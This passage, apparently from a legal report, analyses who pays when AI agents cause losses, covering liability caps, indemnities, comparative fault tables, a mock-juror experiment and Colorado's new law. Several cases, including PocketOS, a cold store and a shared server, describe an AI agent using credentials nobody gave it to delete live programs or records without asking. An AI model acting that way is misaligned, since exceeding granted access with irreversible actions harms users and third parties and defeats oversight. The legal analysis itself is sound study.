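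Courts would probably enforce a liability cap in a business hosting contract. PocketOS could argue that it too faced a standard form with no option to buy more protection, but a business choosing a cloud host has many more alternatives than a sick person does. Courts have also generally enforced releases for services such as gyms.

Anysphere's current contracts choose Texas law, so its customers may not be able to use these California rules. Texas has its own limits, including a requirement that a release from a party's own negligence be specific and conspicuous. The agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence but not the exclusion of lost data, so a customer that proved gross negligence would still have to persuade the court not to enforce the exclusion.

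Consumers have more protection than businesses. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which is one that is grossly one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to refuse. They do this more readily for individuals than for companies. In the European Union, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability under the new product liability directive. The private user whose family photographs an agent deleted could therefore ignore a $100 liability cap, while a company with the same contract might be bound by it.

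### Outsiders and indemnities

The suppliers' terms don't bind strangers, who never agreed to them. But a stranger still needs a tort claim, so the economic loss rule can defeat a rental company's case against Railway even though Railway's cap doesn't apply. The rental companies did have contracts with PocketOS, as its customers, and those contracts may contain a cap much like Railway's.

A stranger whose property is damaged is in a much better position. Suppose a property company uses a cloud-hosted program to control its basement pumps. Its AI agent finds a token and deletes the program, the pumps stop, and water ruins $100,000 of stock in the shop next door. The shop owner can sue both companies for negligence, and neither can use a contractual liability cap to limit the claim. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic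 regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, so a vendor can't be sure how large this exposure is.

Vendors try to shift the risk through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability to outsiders. Suppose the court puts 60% of the fault for the flood on the host and 40% on the property company. Without an indemnity, the host would bear $60,000 and the property company $40,000. If the property company had promised to cover the host for the whole claim, it would bear all $100,000.

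Railway's indemnity covers outsiders' claims that result from the customer's negligence, but it doesn't specify what happens when Railway was also negligent. California courts generally want clear wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence, so a judge might well limit the indemnity to the customer's $40,000. OpenAI's May 2025 clause is broader for businesses that build their own agents because it covers any outsider's claim related to the customer's application. Anthropic's is narrower and doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law.

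The indemnities favour the suppliers. All four suppliers indemnify customers only against intellectual property claims, so a deployer whose agent has flooded a shop isn't covered. Customers' indemnities to suppliers are broader, and in all four contracts the 12-month cap doesn't apply to them. The property company might therefore recover no more than $2,400 from the host for its own losses and still owe the host tens of thousands of dollars for the neighbour's losses.

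An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the flood puts the property company out of business and the company has no insurance, the host still has to pay the shop owner what the court ordered and can't recover the money from anyone.

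## Comparative fault, with a worked division

If no contract settles who pays, a court has to divide the loss. Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party, including the injured one, a percentage of the blame. States differ in how those percentages affect damages, so a business found 50% at fault for its own loss could recover half of it in California and nothing in Georgia.

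An invented case shows the differences. A cold-storage company uses an AI agent to maintain the program that runs its freezers. While fixing a fault in a test copy, the agent finds an account-wide token in a file and deletes the live program from a cloud host. The freezers stop overnight, and $100,000 of frozen fish thaws. The jury divides the fault like this:

| Party | What it did | Share of fault |
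|---|---|---|
| Cold store (deployer) | Left the token in the file and turned off approval prompts | 50% |
| Cloud host (service vendor) | Erased the program instantly, with no way to undo it | 30% |
| Coding-assistant company (agent-software vendor) | Let one setting turn off every check | 15% |
| Model developer | Released a model that it knew sometimes used credentials nobody had given it | 5% |

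These shares are not a prediction about PocketOS. Ruined fish is damage to physical property, so the economic loss rule does not bar the claim. The example also assumes that no contract limits the claim.

### How a jury reaches a percentage

Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* tells juries to consider the strength of the causal connection between each party's conduct and the harm, and the nature of that conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk, whether it was indifferent to it, and whether it meant to do harm. The cold store's share would rise if its manager had read a log of the agent using another project's token, and the host's would rise if customers had already complained about the same deletion command.

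All four companies are factual causes of the loss under the ordinary test, because the fish would have stayed frozen if any one of them had acted differently. But some causal connections are stronger than others. A jury could treat the developer's contribution as slight, because the model presumably ran in many other places without ruining anything and this loss also required mistakes by three other companies. The host's instant deletion, by contrast, turned one bad command directly into a loss.

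No formula combines the two factors. Another careful jury could put the cold store at 40% or 60% on the same evidence, and appeal courts seldom interfere. The shares have to add up to 100%, so each defendant gains if the jury can blame somebody else. Without the model developer on the verdict form, its 5% would be divided among the other three companies.

### Comparing a defect with carelessness

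A seller can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, so its share of responsibility is hard to compare with that of a careless customer. California's highest court faced this problem in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A driver died after he was thrown from a car that allegedly had a defective door latch. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had used neither his shoulder harness nor the door lock. The court admitted it was asking juries to compare unlike things, but thought they could do so and that the result would be fairer than making the manufacturer pay for the driver's own carelessness.

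Under the Texas statute quoted by Bittle (2017), the jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, whether the party contributed through negligence, a defective product or some other breach of a legal standard. Section 17 of the product liability Restatement, listed in H2O's *Third Restatement § 17*, also covers apportionment among the plaintiff, sellers and others. According to its comments, a customer generally has no reason to expect a hidden defect in a new product. So if a bug had stopped the coding assistant's approval prompts from appearing, the jury shouldn't blame the cold store just for failing to discover the bug.

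Pennsylvania long kept negligence out of strict liability cases over unsafe vehicle designs. Jabour (2013) pointed out that the state's 2011 Fair Share Act allowed fault to be apportioned in strict liability actions and left the courts to reconcile the two approaches. In *Roverano v. John Crane* (2020), the state's highest court held that strictly liable defendants in an asbestos case should pay equal shares. It is unclear whether courts would do the same for software. If they split the three vendors' combined $50,000 equally, the model developer would pay $16,667 instead of $5,000.

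### When the deployer is the plaintiff

Suppose the fish belonged to the cold store, which sues the three vendors. What it recovers depends on the state, and sometimes on a single percentage point:

| Rule | States that use it | Cold store 49% at fault | 50% at fault | 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: the award falls by the plaintiff's share | California, New York | $51,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
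| No recovery at 50% or more | Georgia, Colorado | $51,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No recovery above 50% | Pennsylvania, Texas | $51,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence: no recovery at any level of fault | Maryland, Virginia | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls these sudden drops "cliffs". A vendor that persuades a Texas jury to move one point of fault from itself to the cold store saves the vendors a combined $50,000, compared with $1,000 in California.

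Contributory negligence is the oldest and harshest of these rules. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains that even a minimal contribution to one's own injury defeats the claim. FindLaw lists Alabama, North Carolina, Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia as the jurisdictions that kept the rule. The District has since relaxed it for pedestrians and cyclists, but that exception wouldn't cover the cold store. In Maryland, a customer's ordinary carelessness is generally no defence to strict product liability. The cold store might therefore lose its whole negligence claim there and still recover in full for a defective product, if the court accepted that software is a product.

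States with a cut-off also have to decide whose fault to compare with the plaintiff's. South Carolina uses the combined fault of all the defendants, according to FindLaw. In negligence cases, Wisconsin compares the plaintiff's fault with each defendant's separately. The cold store would recover nothing in Wisconsin because its 50% share is more than the host's 30%, even though the three vendors' combined share is also 50%. A deployer 31% at fault could recover nothing if its three vendors were at 30%, 20% and 19%. Wisconsin's rule therefore protects each supplier when fault is spread across a long chain of them.

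The choice of defendants can also affect whether a plaintiff recovers. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Comparative negligence*, the statute amended by the Fair Share Act, compares the plaintiff's negligence with that of the defendants "against whom recovery is sought". Under that wording, a cold store that was 50% at fault might lose if it sued only the host, even though it could have won by suing all three vendors.

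The same statute covers negligence that causes death or injury "to person or property". Fish are property, so the statute covers harm to them. But if PocketOS sued in Pennsylvania and the court decided that deleted data was not property, the statute might not apply. PocketOS could then face the old rule that any carelessness by the plaintiff defeats a negligence claim.

### When a third party sues and the deployer cannot pay

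Now suppose the fish belonged to a wholesaler that rented space in the cold store and did nothing wrong. The wholesaler wins against all four companies, but the cold store has gone out of business and has no insurance, so the wholesaler can't collect the store's 50% share, or $50,000, from it.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the wholesaler never gets the missing $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can collect the whole award from any one defendant, such as the model developer, which is 5% at fault but has plenty of money. A third approach reallocates the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault.

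| Who bears the $100,000 | Several liability | Joint and several liability, if the developer pays first | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Coding-assistant company | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Model developer | $5,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| Cold store | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wholesaler | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

The developer ends up paying $55,000 after contribution, the right of a defendant who has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. It pays the wholesaler $100,000, then collects $30,000 from the host and $15,000 from the coding-assistant company. It is also entitled to $50,000 from the cold store but cannot collect it.

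Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics gives the usual reason for joint and several liability, which is that the other wrongdoers, not the innocent victim, should bear the risk that a defendant can't pay. The objection is that the developer pays eleven times its share because its customer's customer went bankrupt. Reallocation answers both concerns fairly well. The three solvent companies have 50 points of fault between them, and the developer has five of those, so it pays a tenth of the missing $50,000.

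If the victim was partly to blame, reallocation usually gives the victim part of the missing share. Suppose the wholesaler ignored a temperature alarm, and the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the wholesaler, 50% to the cold store, 24% to the host, 12% to the coding-assistant company and 4% to the developer. Reallocation doubles every share except the cold store's. The wholesaler bears $20,000 of its loss and recovers $80,000. It would recover $90,000 under joint and several liability and $40,000 under several liability.

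The American Law Institute's apportionment Restatement sets out these approaches as alternative "tracks", without choosing between them, because states had adopted different rules. Another track makes a defendant liable for the whole award if its share of fault reaches a threshold, which is 60% in Pennsylvania and anything over 50% in Texas. None of the solvent vendors in the example comes close to either threshold.

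California limits each defendant's liability to its own share of fault only for noneconomic damages, as in *Diaz v. Carcamo*. The loss of the fish is entirely economic, so a model developer found 5% at fault could have to pay for all of it. The limit therefore gives minor defendants little protection when an agent destroys property.

### Contribution and contracts

Contribution is less reliable than it looks in the table, because the developer has to pay the wholesaler first and then pursue the others, perhaps in a separate lawsuit. The developer can recover only from those who are also legally liable to the wholesaler.

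Under Pennsylvania's statute, a defendant can recover all or part of what it paid "pursuant to the terms of a contractual agreement", which includes an indemnity. The jury's percentages are therefore a starting point, and the vendors' contracts may change how much each one finally pays.

Nguyen and colleagues expect a company that offers an AI system and the company that trained its model to settle their shares this way, because both are usually corporations that can bargain. That is plausible for Cursor and Anthropic, but much less so for a small deployer that accepted the vendor's standard terms online.

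### Parties missing from the courtroom

A claimant might leave a party out of the lawsuit because it is bankrupt, abroad, unknown or bound to arbitrate. For example, anonymous volunteers might have written the free software used to build the cold store's agent. States differ on whether the jury can assign fault to parties who aren't in the lawsuit.

Texas quite freely lets juries assign fault to parties the plaintiff didn't sue. According to Bittle, the jury assigns percentages to claimants, defendants, anyone who has settled, and any "responsible third party" whom a defendant has properly named. If the wholesaler sued only the host and the coding-assistant company, those two could name the cold store and the model developer as responsible third parties. The wholesaler would then collect $45,000, and the lawsuit would include no other defendant to pay the remaining $55,000.

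Pennsylvania's statute is narrower about people outside the case. It has the jury consider those who left the case by settling with the plaintiff, if a party asks and offers proof. Suppose the developer settles with the wholesaler for $2,000 and the jury later assigns it 5% of the fault, or $5,000. Under several liability, the wholesaler cannot recover the other $3,000 from anyone.

Under these rules, a claimant has good reason to sue everyone at once, including a developer it considers barely responsible. Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* describes the subject as technical but with substantial policy implications, and says the Restatement's rules especially affect cases with two or more defendants, whether or not those defendants are solvent or have been sued. In the example, it could matter more to the wholesaler whether an anonymous volunteer may be listed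 on the verdict form than what the volunteer did.

### Where the agent's own share goes

Jurors may feel that the AI agent deserves some of the blame, but they can't assign it a share because it isn't a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang compare harm done by an agent to harm done by an animal, for which the victim sues the owner or keeper. The comparison leaves some doubt about whom to sue over an AI agent, since the vendor owns the software while the deployer, as its keeper, decides what it can access.

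Suppose the jurors would like to put 20% on the agent, 40% on the cold store, 24% on the host, 12% on the coding-assistant company and 4% on the developer. The agent's 20% has to go somewhere:

| Treatment of the agent's 20% | Cold store | Host | Coding-assistant company | Developer | Cold store recovers in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in proportion | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | $50,000 |
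| Charged to the cold store | 60% | 24% | 12% | 4% | $0 |
| Charged to the coding-assistant company | 40% | 24% | 32% | 4% | $60,000 |

The choice is worth up to $60,000 to the cold store, even though the findings about each company's conduct stay the same. The judge should tell the jury from the start that the agent has no share of the fault. Jurors would then assess the token, the prompts, the deletion command and the model's testing directly.

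Sometimes the law does add one party's share to another's. Under Section 13 of the apportionment Restatement, a person with imputed liability for someone else's wrong is liable for that person's whole share, even in states that otherwise use several liability. If the jury put 15% on the employee who left the token in the file and 35% on the cold store for poor supervision, the cold store would be liable for 50%.

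The rule clearly applies to human employees acting within the scope of their jobs. A court could apply it to an AI agent only if it first treated the agent's act as a wrong that can be imputed to someone. Even then, the agent would have no separate share of fault to add unless the jury had improperly assigned it one.

An employer that is liable only because of its relationship with the worker also can't use apportionment to escape its share. *Apportionment of Damages* describes a Georgia case, *PN Express v. Zegel*, in which a company argued that the employee worked for someone else, who was not a party. The court held that a liable but passive defendant could not reduce its share by shifting the loss to a nonparty. A court might likewise prevent a deployer held liable for an engineer's mistake from assigning part of that liability to the agency that supplied the engineer.

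### Spencer v. Johnson

A Pennsylvania car accident shows how much money can depend on whether two shares of fault are added together. Keith Spencer was crossing a Philadelphia street in 2014 when a Ford Escape hit him. According to The Legal Intelligencer (2021), a union owned the car and had provided it to its employee Tina Gainer Johnson. Her husband, Cleveland Johnson, was driving it drunk.

The jury awarded Spencer about $12.9 million. It put 36% of the fault on Cleveland Johnson, 19% on Tina Gainer Johnson and 45% on the union that employed her. The union's share was below Pennsylvania's 60% threshold for liability for the whole award, so it owed about $5.8 million. The trial judge refused Spencer's request to add the employee's 19% to the union's 45%, which would have brought the union to 64% and made it liable for the full amount.

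The Superior Court, a state appeal court, reversed that decision in March 2021. The verdict form had not asked whether Gainer Johnson was acting within the scope of her employment when her husband took the car. Eckert Seamans' *The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's Interpretation of The Fair Share Act* (2021) explains that the court found she was acting within it, and read the ambiguity in the verdict in Spencer's favour because he had won. White and Williams' *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* adds that the court blamed the union for not asking the jury to separate her own liability from the union's liability for her. A deployer with a careless employee on the verdict form therefore has good reason to insist that the jury separate the two.

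The court also said it would have held the union liable for everything even without the 64%, because it read the Fair Share Act as applying only when the plaintiff's own negligence is at issue. The statute's section on defendants' shares contains no such limit and makes liability several unless an exception applies. Eckert Seamans, a law firm that represents defendants, considered this part of the opinion arguably dicta, remarks that weren't needed to decide the case and don't bind later courts. Lesinski and Haas (2021), in *Does the Fair Share Act Apply to Faultless Plaintiffs?*, called the decision "alarming" for defendants.

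The full Superior Court declined to rehear the case in May 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which had urged a rehearing. Tort Talk's *Corrected Link to Fair Share Act Decision by the Pennsylvania Superior Court* (2021) reports that the parties then settled, so the state's highest court never reviewed the case. Farrell (2024), in *Reshaping Applicability of The Pennsylvania Fair Share Act*, found that Pennsylvania courts had nevertheless treated the second reason as binding. His example is *Snyder v. Hunt*, an unpublished decision in which the court refused to apply the Act because the defendants had not tried to prove any negligence by the plaintiff.

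Farrell illustrates the effect with a hospital that is 5% at fault for a patient's $10 million injury, while the surgeon who is mostly to blame has no money. The hospital may have to pay all $10 million if the patient did nothing wrong, but it owes only $500,000 if the jury assigns 1% of the fault to the patient.

The fish wholesaler would face the same problem in Pennsylvania. If it were blameless, it could collect the full $100,000 from any vendor. If the jury moved one point of fault from the cold store to the wholesaler for ignoring an alarm, the vendors would owe only their own shares, which total $50,000, and the wholesaler would bear the other half of its loss. The vendors would therefore have a strong reason to search its records for a small mistake.

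### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, divides fault between the companies that make certain AI systems and those that use them. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and applies to decisions made from that date.

Section 6-1-1707 covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or housing. Courts must divide fault between deployers and developers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The section doesn't impose joint and several liability or let anyone assign fault to the claimant unless existing law already does. It also creates no new right to sue, so the claimant needs a claim under another law.

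None of this would have helped PocketOS, whose loss did not involve discrimination. But excessive permissions could matter in a case the law does cover. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to rank job applicants, and the vendor instructs the employer to give the agent only the application forms. The employer instead connects the agent to its entire staff archive, including medical records, and the agent marks down former employees who took disability leave.

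Under section 6-1-1707, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The vendor in this example could argue that it owes nothing, because the employer supplied records the instructions had excluded. If the vendor's standard setup had connected the archive automatically, that argument would probably fail, and the court would have to compare the two companies' fault. The law gives vendors a reason to state in writing what an agent should be able to access, and to make the default settings match.

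The law also restricts the contracts that usually shift these losses. It voids any clause that makes the employer or the vendor cover liability for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. The vendor can keep its protection if the employer used the system in an unintended way and the vendor had supplied the documentation the law requires. Both companies may still buy insurance.

The company that trained the underlying model may be left out of the division. A component maker counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such decisions, but not if someone built the component into the system without the maker's actual knowledge. The maker of a general-purpose model could easily fall outside this definition, leaving the employer and the agent's vendor to divide the fault.

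## How mock jurors divide blame

The closest evidence of how a jury would choose percentages like those in the cold-store case is an experiment that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026. They asked 199 Americans, recruited through the research website Prolific, to act as jurors in cases about generative AI. Each person judged two of four short scenarios, in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued two defendants. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

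The paper uses "deployer" for the company that both developed the AI system and offers it, and "user" for the person who prompts the system and may also decide what it can access. Here, "vendor" means that company and "user" means that person.

After some training in the basics of negligence, the jurors divided the blame three times:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the vendor, the user and the AI system itself.
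2. They learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the blame among the other three.
3. They learned how their percentages would change the award, and divided the blame again with a calculator showing the amounts.

### The Data Loss scenario

In one scenario, Data Loss, an AI agent has too much access. Mr V, who owns an online electronics store, persuades his neighbour Mr U, who owns a restaurant, to share a server. Mr V manages the server and stores both businesses' data under one password, without clear labels. He ignores two emails from the server provider recommending its free backups and better labelling.

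Mr U later gives the password to an AI agent and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention Mr V's data. The agent finds the server full. It assumes a restaurant doesn't need order records more than a week old, and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted records belong to Mr V, who sues Mr U and the vendor.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the facts to suggest that Mr V was 50% at fault and Mr U and the vendor 25% each. Mr V had promised to manage the server properly and could have backed it up. Mr U could have warned the agent about the other data, and the vendor could have made the agent ask before deleting files, but neither had a specific duty to protect Mr V's data.

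With the AI system off the list, the jurors assigned Mr V an average of 41.2% of the fault, leaving 58.8% for Mr U and the vendor together. Mr V would then recover $58,800 in California. But the jurors disagreed a lot. In one set of 51 responses, 17 put between 50% and 70% of the fault on Mr V, enough for him to lose his whole claim in Georgia. A real jury has to agree on one figure, which an average of separate answers doesn't predict.

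The jurors were more consistent about which party deserved more blame than about how much more. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When a juror's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of 381 comparisons. When the answers were the same for both parties, their shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of 287 comparisons. A lawyer might be able to predict which company a jury will blame most, but not whether the jury will assign a claimant 49% or 51% of the fault.

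PocketOS's share of the blame could easily be higher than Mr V's, because PocketOS chose its agent and left a token where the agent could find it. Mr V had poor backups but didn't choose the agent. On the other hand, Mr V didn't sue the server provider, so the jurors couldn't assign any fault to the company in Railway's position.

The experiment also left out most of what happens at a trial. The jurors read a paragraph of facts, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and never discussed the case together. One-line notes settled points that the parties would normally dispute, such as whether the vendor could "easily" have added a confirmation step. The jurors weren't typical, since all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed 100 or more earlier Prolific studies.

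### Where the AI system's share went

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both scenarios, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. Jurors did so in 37% of the Data Loss responses, but in fewer than 10% of responses about a weight-loss plan, where the AI system's advice hadn't caused the injury.

One juror gave the agent 65% of the blame for the data loss because it had deleted business records without checking with anyone. The same juror gave the vendor no separate blame, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another put 35% on the agent but pointed out that it could delete files only if the vendor's settings allowed it. Jurors who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel pain were hardly more likely to blame the agent in the scenario.

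To see where this blame went once the AI system was off the list, Nguyen and colleagues compared each juror's first two answers. Their example comes from a scenario about a leaked manuscript. An author emails his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The vendor trains the system on the upload, other users get the system to reproduce long excerpts, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors began with the same division, including 15% for the AI system, and then reassigned that 15% differently:

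| | Author (victim) | Vendor | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the vendor takes the whole 15% | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Juror P167's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror P099's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror P033's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

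The paper defines "blame leakage" as blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user, and measures it in two ways. The absolute measure counts any noticeable part of the AI system's share that the vendor doesn't absorb, so it includes both P099 and P033. The proportional measure counts only changes beyond those in the third row of the table, so it includes P033 but not P099, who only scaled up the other shares.

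The jurors had put some fault on the AI system in 97 usable responses. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two responses where the AI system had received all the fault and there were no other shares to scale up.

The 73% figure is alarming only if you think the vendor should take all of the AI system's blame, a position the researchers discuss but don't fully commit to. P099 kept the same view of how the author, the editor and the vendor compared, which is hard to call a mistake. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors turned against the victim or the user, but it rests on only 26 responses. The study also had no control group that divided the blame twice with the AI system included both times, so some jurors might have changed their answers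 anyway.

Real jurors would never see the AI system on a verdict form, so they might divide the fault differently from mock jurors who first blamed it and then had to take that blame back. The experiment can't show whether they would, because every participant started with the AI system on the list.

### Telling jurors about the cut-offs

Before the third round, two-thirds of the jurors learned one of four rules with a cut-off: contributory negligence, a bar on recovery at 50% fault, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault. The rest learned only rules without a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues expected the cut-offs to lead jurors to assign percentages of fault that helped the victim.

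None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. When the researchers combined them, the share of answers on the victim's side of the cut-off rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Jurors who had learned a cut-off rule crossed the cut-off in 10 of 258 responses, nine of them in the victim's favour. Jurors who hadn't been told about the cut-off crossed it in 3 of 131 responses.

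None of the jurors who crossed a cut-off mentioned the money when explaining why. One made a "small adjustment" to Mr V's share of the blame for the data loss, from 50% to 49%, which would raise his award from nothing to $51,000. In the manuscript case, another raised the vendor's share from 10% to exactly 51%. This juror assumed, without support from the scenario, that the vendor had given the editor reason to think the manuscript would be safe.

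Jurors rarely crossed a cut-off, partly because many weren't near one. Among jurors who learned about the 50% bar, 27 responses had previously put the victim's share of the blame between 50% and 70%, and only three of these then fell below the bar. Each rule was also tested on only about 30 responses per scenario, too few to detect a modest effect.

Real verdicts suggest that cut-offs matter more. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) examined 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005. Juries put more than half the fault on the plaintiff in 21.9% of cases in states with no cut-off, but in only 7.6% of cases in states that bar recovery by plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault.

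Some of that gap probably exists because people who are mostly to blame seldom sue where they would get nothing. But juries in states with a cut-off also chose figures from 40% to 50% more often, in about 40% of cases compared with 28% elsewhere. Best and Donohue argue that plaintiffs can't predict their own share well enough to explain this, so juries must have been adjusting their findings. Most states allow or require judges to tell juries about the cut-off. A vendor trying to raise a deployer's share of fault from 50% to 51% in Texas may therefore find it harder than the experiment suggests.

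### Other studies of blame

More recent experiments suggest that a deployer's share of blame may depend on who else is involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, after which it hacked into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, and the AI system averaged 78 and the user 45. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the user averaged 87 and the system 47.

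Adding a developer that had skipped its safety tests reduced the blame on the user, but not on the AI system. Describing the system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, had a similar effect, lowering the user's average rating from 50 to 28. If jurors react the same way, PocketOS would benefit from having Anthropic and Cursor listed separately on the verdict form. These ratings aren't shares of a fixed total, though, and the user in the story hadn't been careless with passwords.

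Older studies of other kinds of automation have produced mixed results. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) tested cases in which a machine handed control to a person shortly before something went wrong, including a crash involving a partly self-driving car. People eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the person, even when that person had little chance of preventing the harm. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between the two. A user who has to judge a dangerous command after approving hundreds of harmless ones is in a similar position, so jurors may be too hard on users who click "approve".

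Trial judges put more fault on a self-driving taxi than on one with a human driver in an otherwise identical accident. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* surveyed 967 trial judges, and in one test a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking while texting. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges put an average of 52% of the fault on the taxi if it drove itself and 43% if a person was driving. That would leave the pedestrian with 48% of the fault in the first case and 57% in the second. In Georgia, the pedestrian could recover about half the loss from the self-driving taxi's company but nothing from the human driver.

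### The case for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single harm. They reason that users usually have less money than vendors, so the victim may go unpaid if blame shifts to the user. They also think jurors are unlikely to invent fault because of the rule, since their mock jurors rarely changed sides after learning about it. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

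The leaked manuscript shows how much the proposal would help. Suppose the editor has no money, and a court adopts one of the three jurors' second answers:

| Division | Author recovers under several liability | Author recovers under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| P167: the vendor takes the AI system's share | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099: all shares grow in proportion | $47,000 | $88,000 |
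| P033: blame moves to the author and the editor | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability makes up for blame that moved to the editor, but not for blame that moved to the author, who still loses $15,000 more under P033's division than under P167's. The researchers acknowledge this limit. In 23 of the 97 responses, blame moved only to the victim, so the proposal wouldn't help at all.

The table also shows that the author would benefit even if no blame had shifted. The main argument for the rule is therefore still the usual one about bankrupt defendants. The experiment adds little to that argument, because it didn't measure how often users of AI systems can't pay.

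The evidence that jurors wouldn't abuse the rule is better, but incomplete. Jurors put the vendor's fault at zero in 58 responses before learning about ordinary joint and several liability, and they raised it afterwards in only two of them. But nobody told them whether the user could pay. Jurors would have the strongest reason to find a wealthy vendor 1% at fault if they believed the victim would otherwise get nothing. Courts usually keep evidence of wealth from juries too, but real jurors may guess that a software company has more money than a restaurant owner.

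The researchers accept that the rule could be costly for small AI companies. It could also be costly for small deployers, because it covers users of AI as well as sellers. If the rental companies proved that PocketOS had been careless with the token, they could collect the whole award from PocketOS, even if a jury had put most of the fault on Cursor.

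## What each division of the loss would encourage

The prospect of paying damages affects how careful companies are before anything goes wrong. Economists compare liability rules largely by this effect, and a small model with invented numbers can illustrate their reasoning.

A deployer runs an AI agent that might cause a stranger a $100,000 loss during the year. The deployer can narrow the agent's access for $1,000. The vendor can add a confirmation step for $1,500. "Vendor" here means whichever supplier is able to add that step.

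| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Deployer only | $1,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Vendor only | $1,500 | 5% | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| Both | $2,500 | 1% | $1,000 | $3,500 |

The total is lowest when both companies take care. We assume for now that they can't bargain with each other, that each can pay any judgment, and that courts make no mistakes.

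### What each company does

If the deployer alone is strictly liable, it pays for the loss however careful it was. It expects to pay $10,000 if it does nothing and a total of $5,000 if it narrows the agent's access, so it narrows the access. The vendor owes nothing whether or not it spends its $1,500, so it doesn't spend it.

If the vendor alone is strictly liable, it adds the confirmation step, because $6,500 is less than $10,000. The deployer has no reason to spend $1,000 to reduce a loss that the vendor bears.

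Negligence with comparative fault would encourage both the deployer and the vendor to take care, because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. If the vendor has added a confirmation step, a deployer that leaves the access broad is the only careless party, and it would save $1,000 but expect to pay $5,000. If the deployer has narrowed the access, a vendor that omits the confirmation step would save $1,500 but expect to pay $4,000.

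The jury's percentages don't affect this result. They apply only if both companies were careless, and the deployer would accept that outcome only if its share was 10% or less, the vendor only if its share was 15% or less. Both conditions can't be met, because the shares must add up to 100%. Mock jurors' wide disagreement over percentages might therefore do little harm to safety, as long as juries agree on which conduct was careless.

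The percentages matter much more if both companies are strictly liable in fixed shares, because a careful company still pays. Suppose the law always charges the deployer 60% and the vendor 40%. Once the deployer has narrowed the access, the confirmation step prevents $3,000 of expected loss but saves the vendor only $1,200, less than the step costs. With these numbers, both companies would take care only if the deployer's share were between 25% and 50%.

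| Rule | Deployer narrows access? | Vendor adds the step? | Total expected cost | Expected loss left with the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone strictly liable | Yes | No | $5,000 | $0 |
| Vendor alone strictly liable | No | Yes | $6,500 | $0 |
| Both strictly liable, split 60/40 | Yes | No | $5,000 | $0 |
| Negligence with comparative fault | Yes | Yes | $3,500 | $1,000 |

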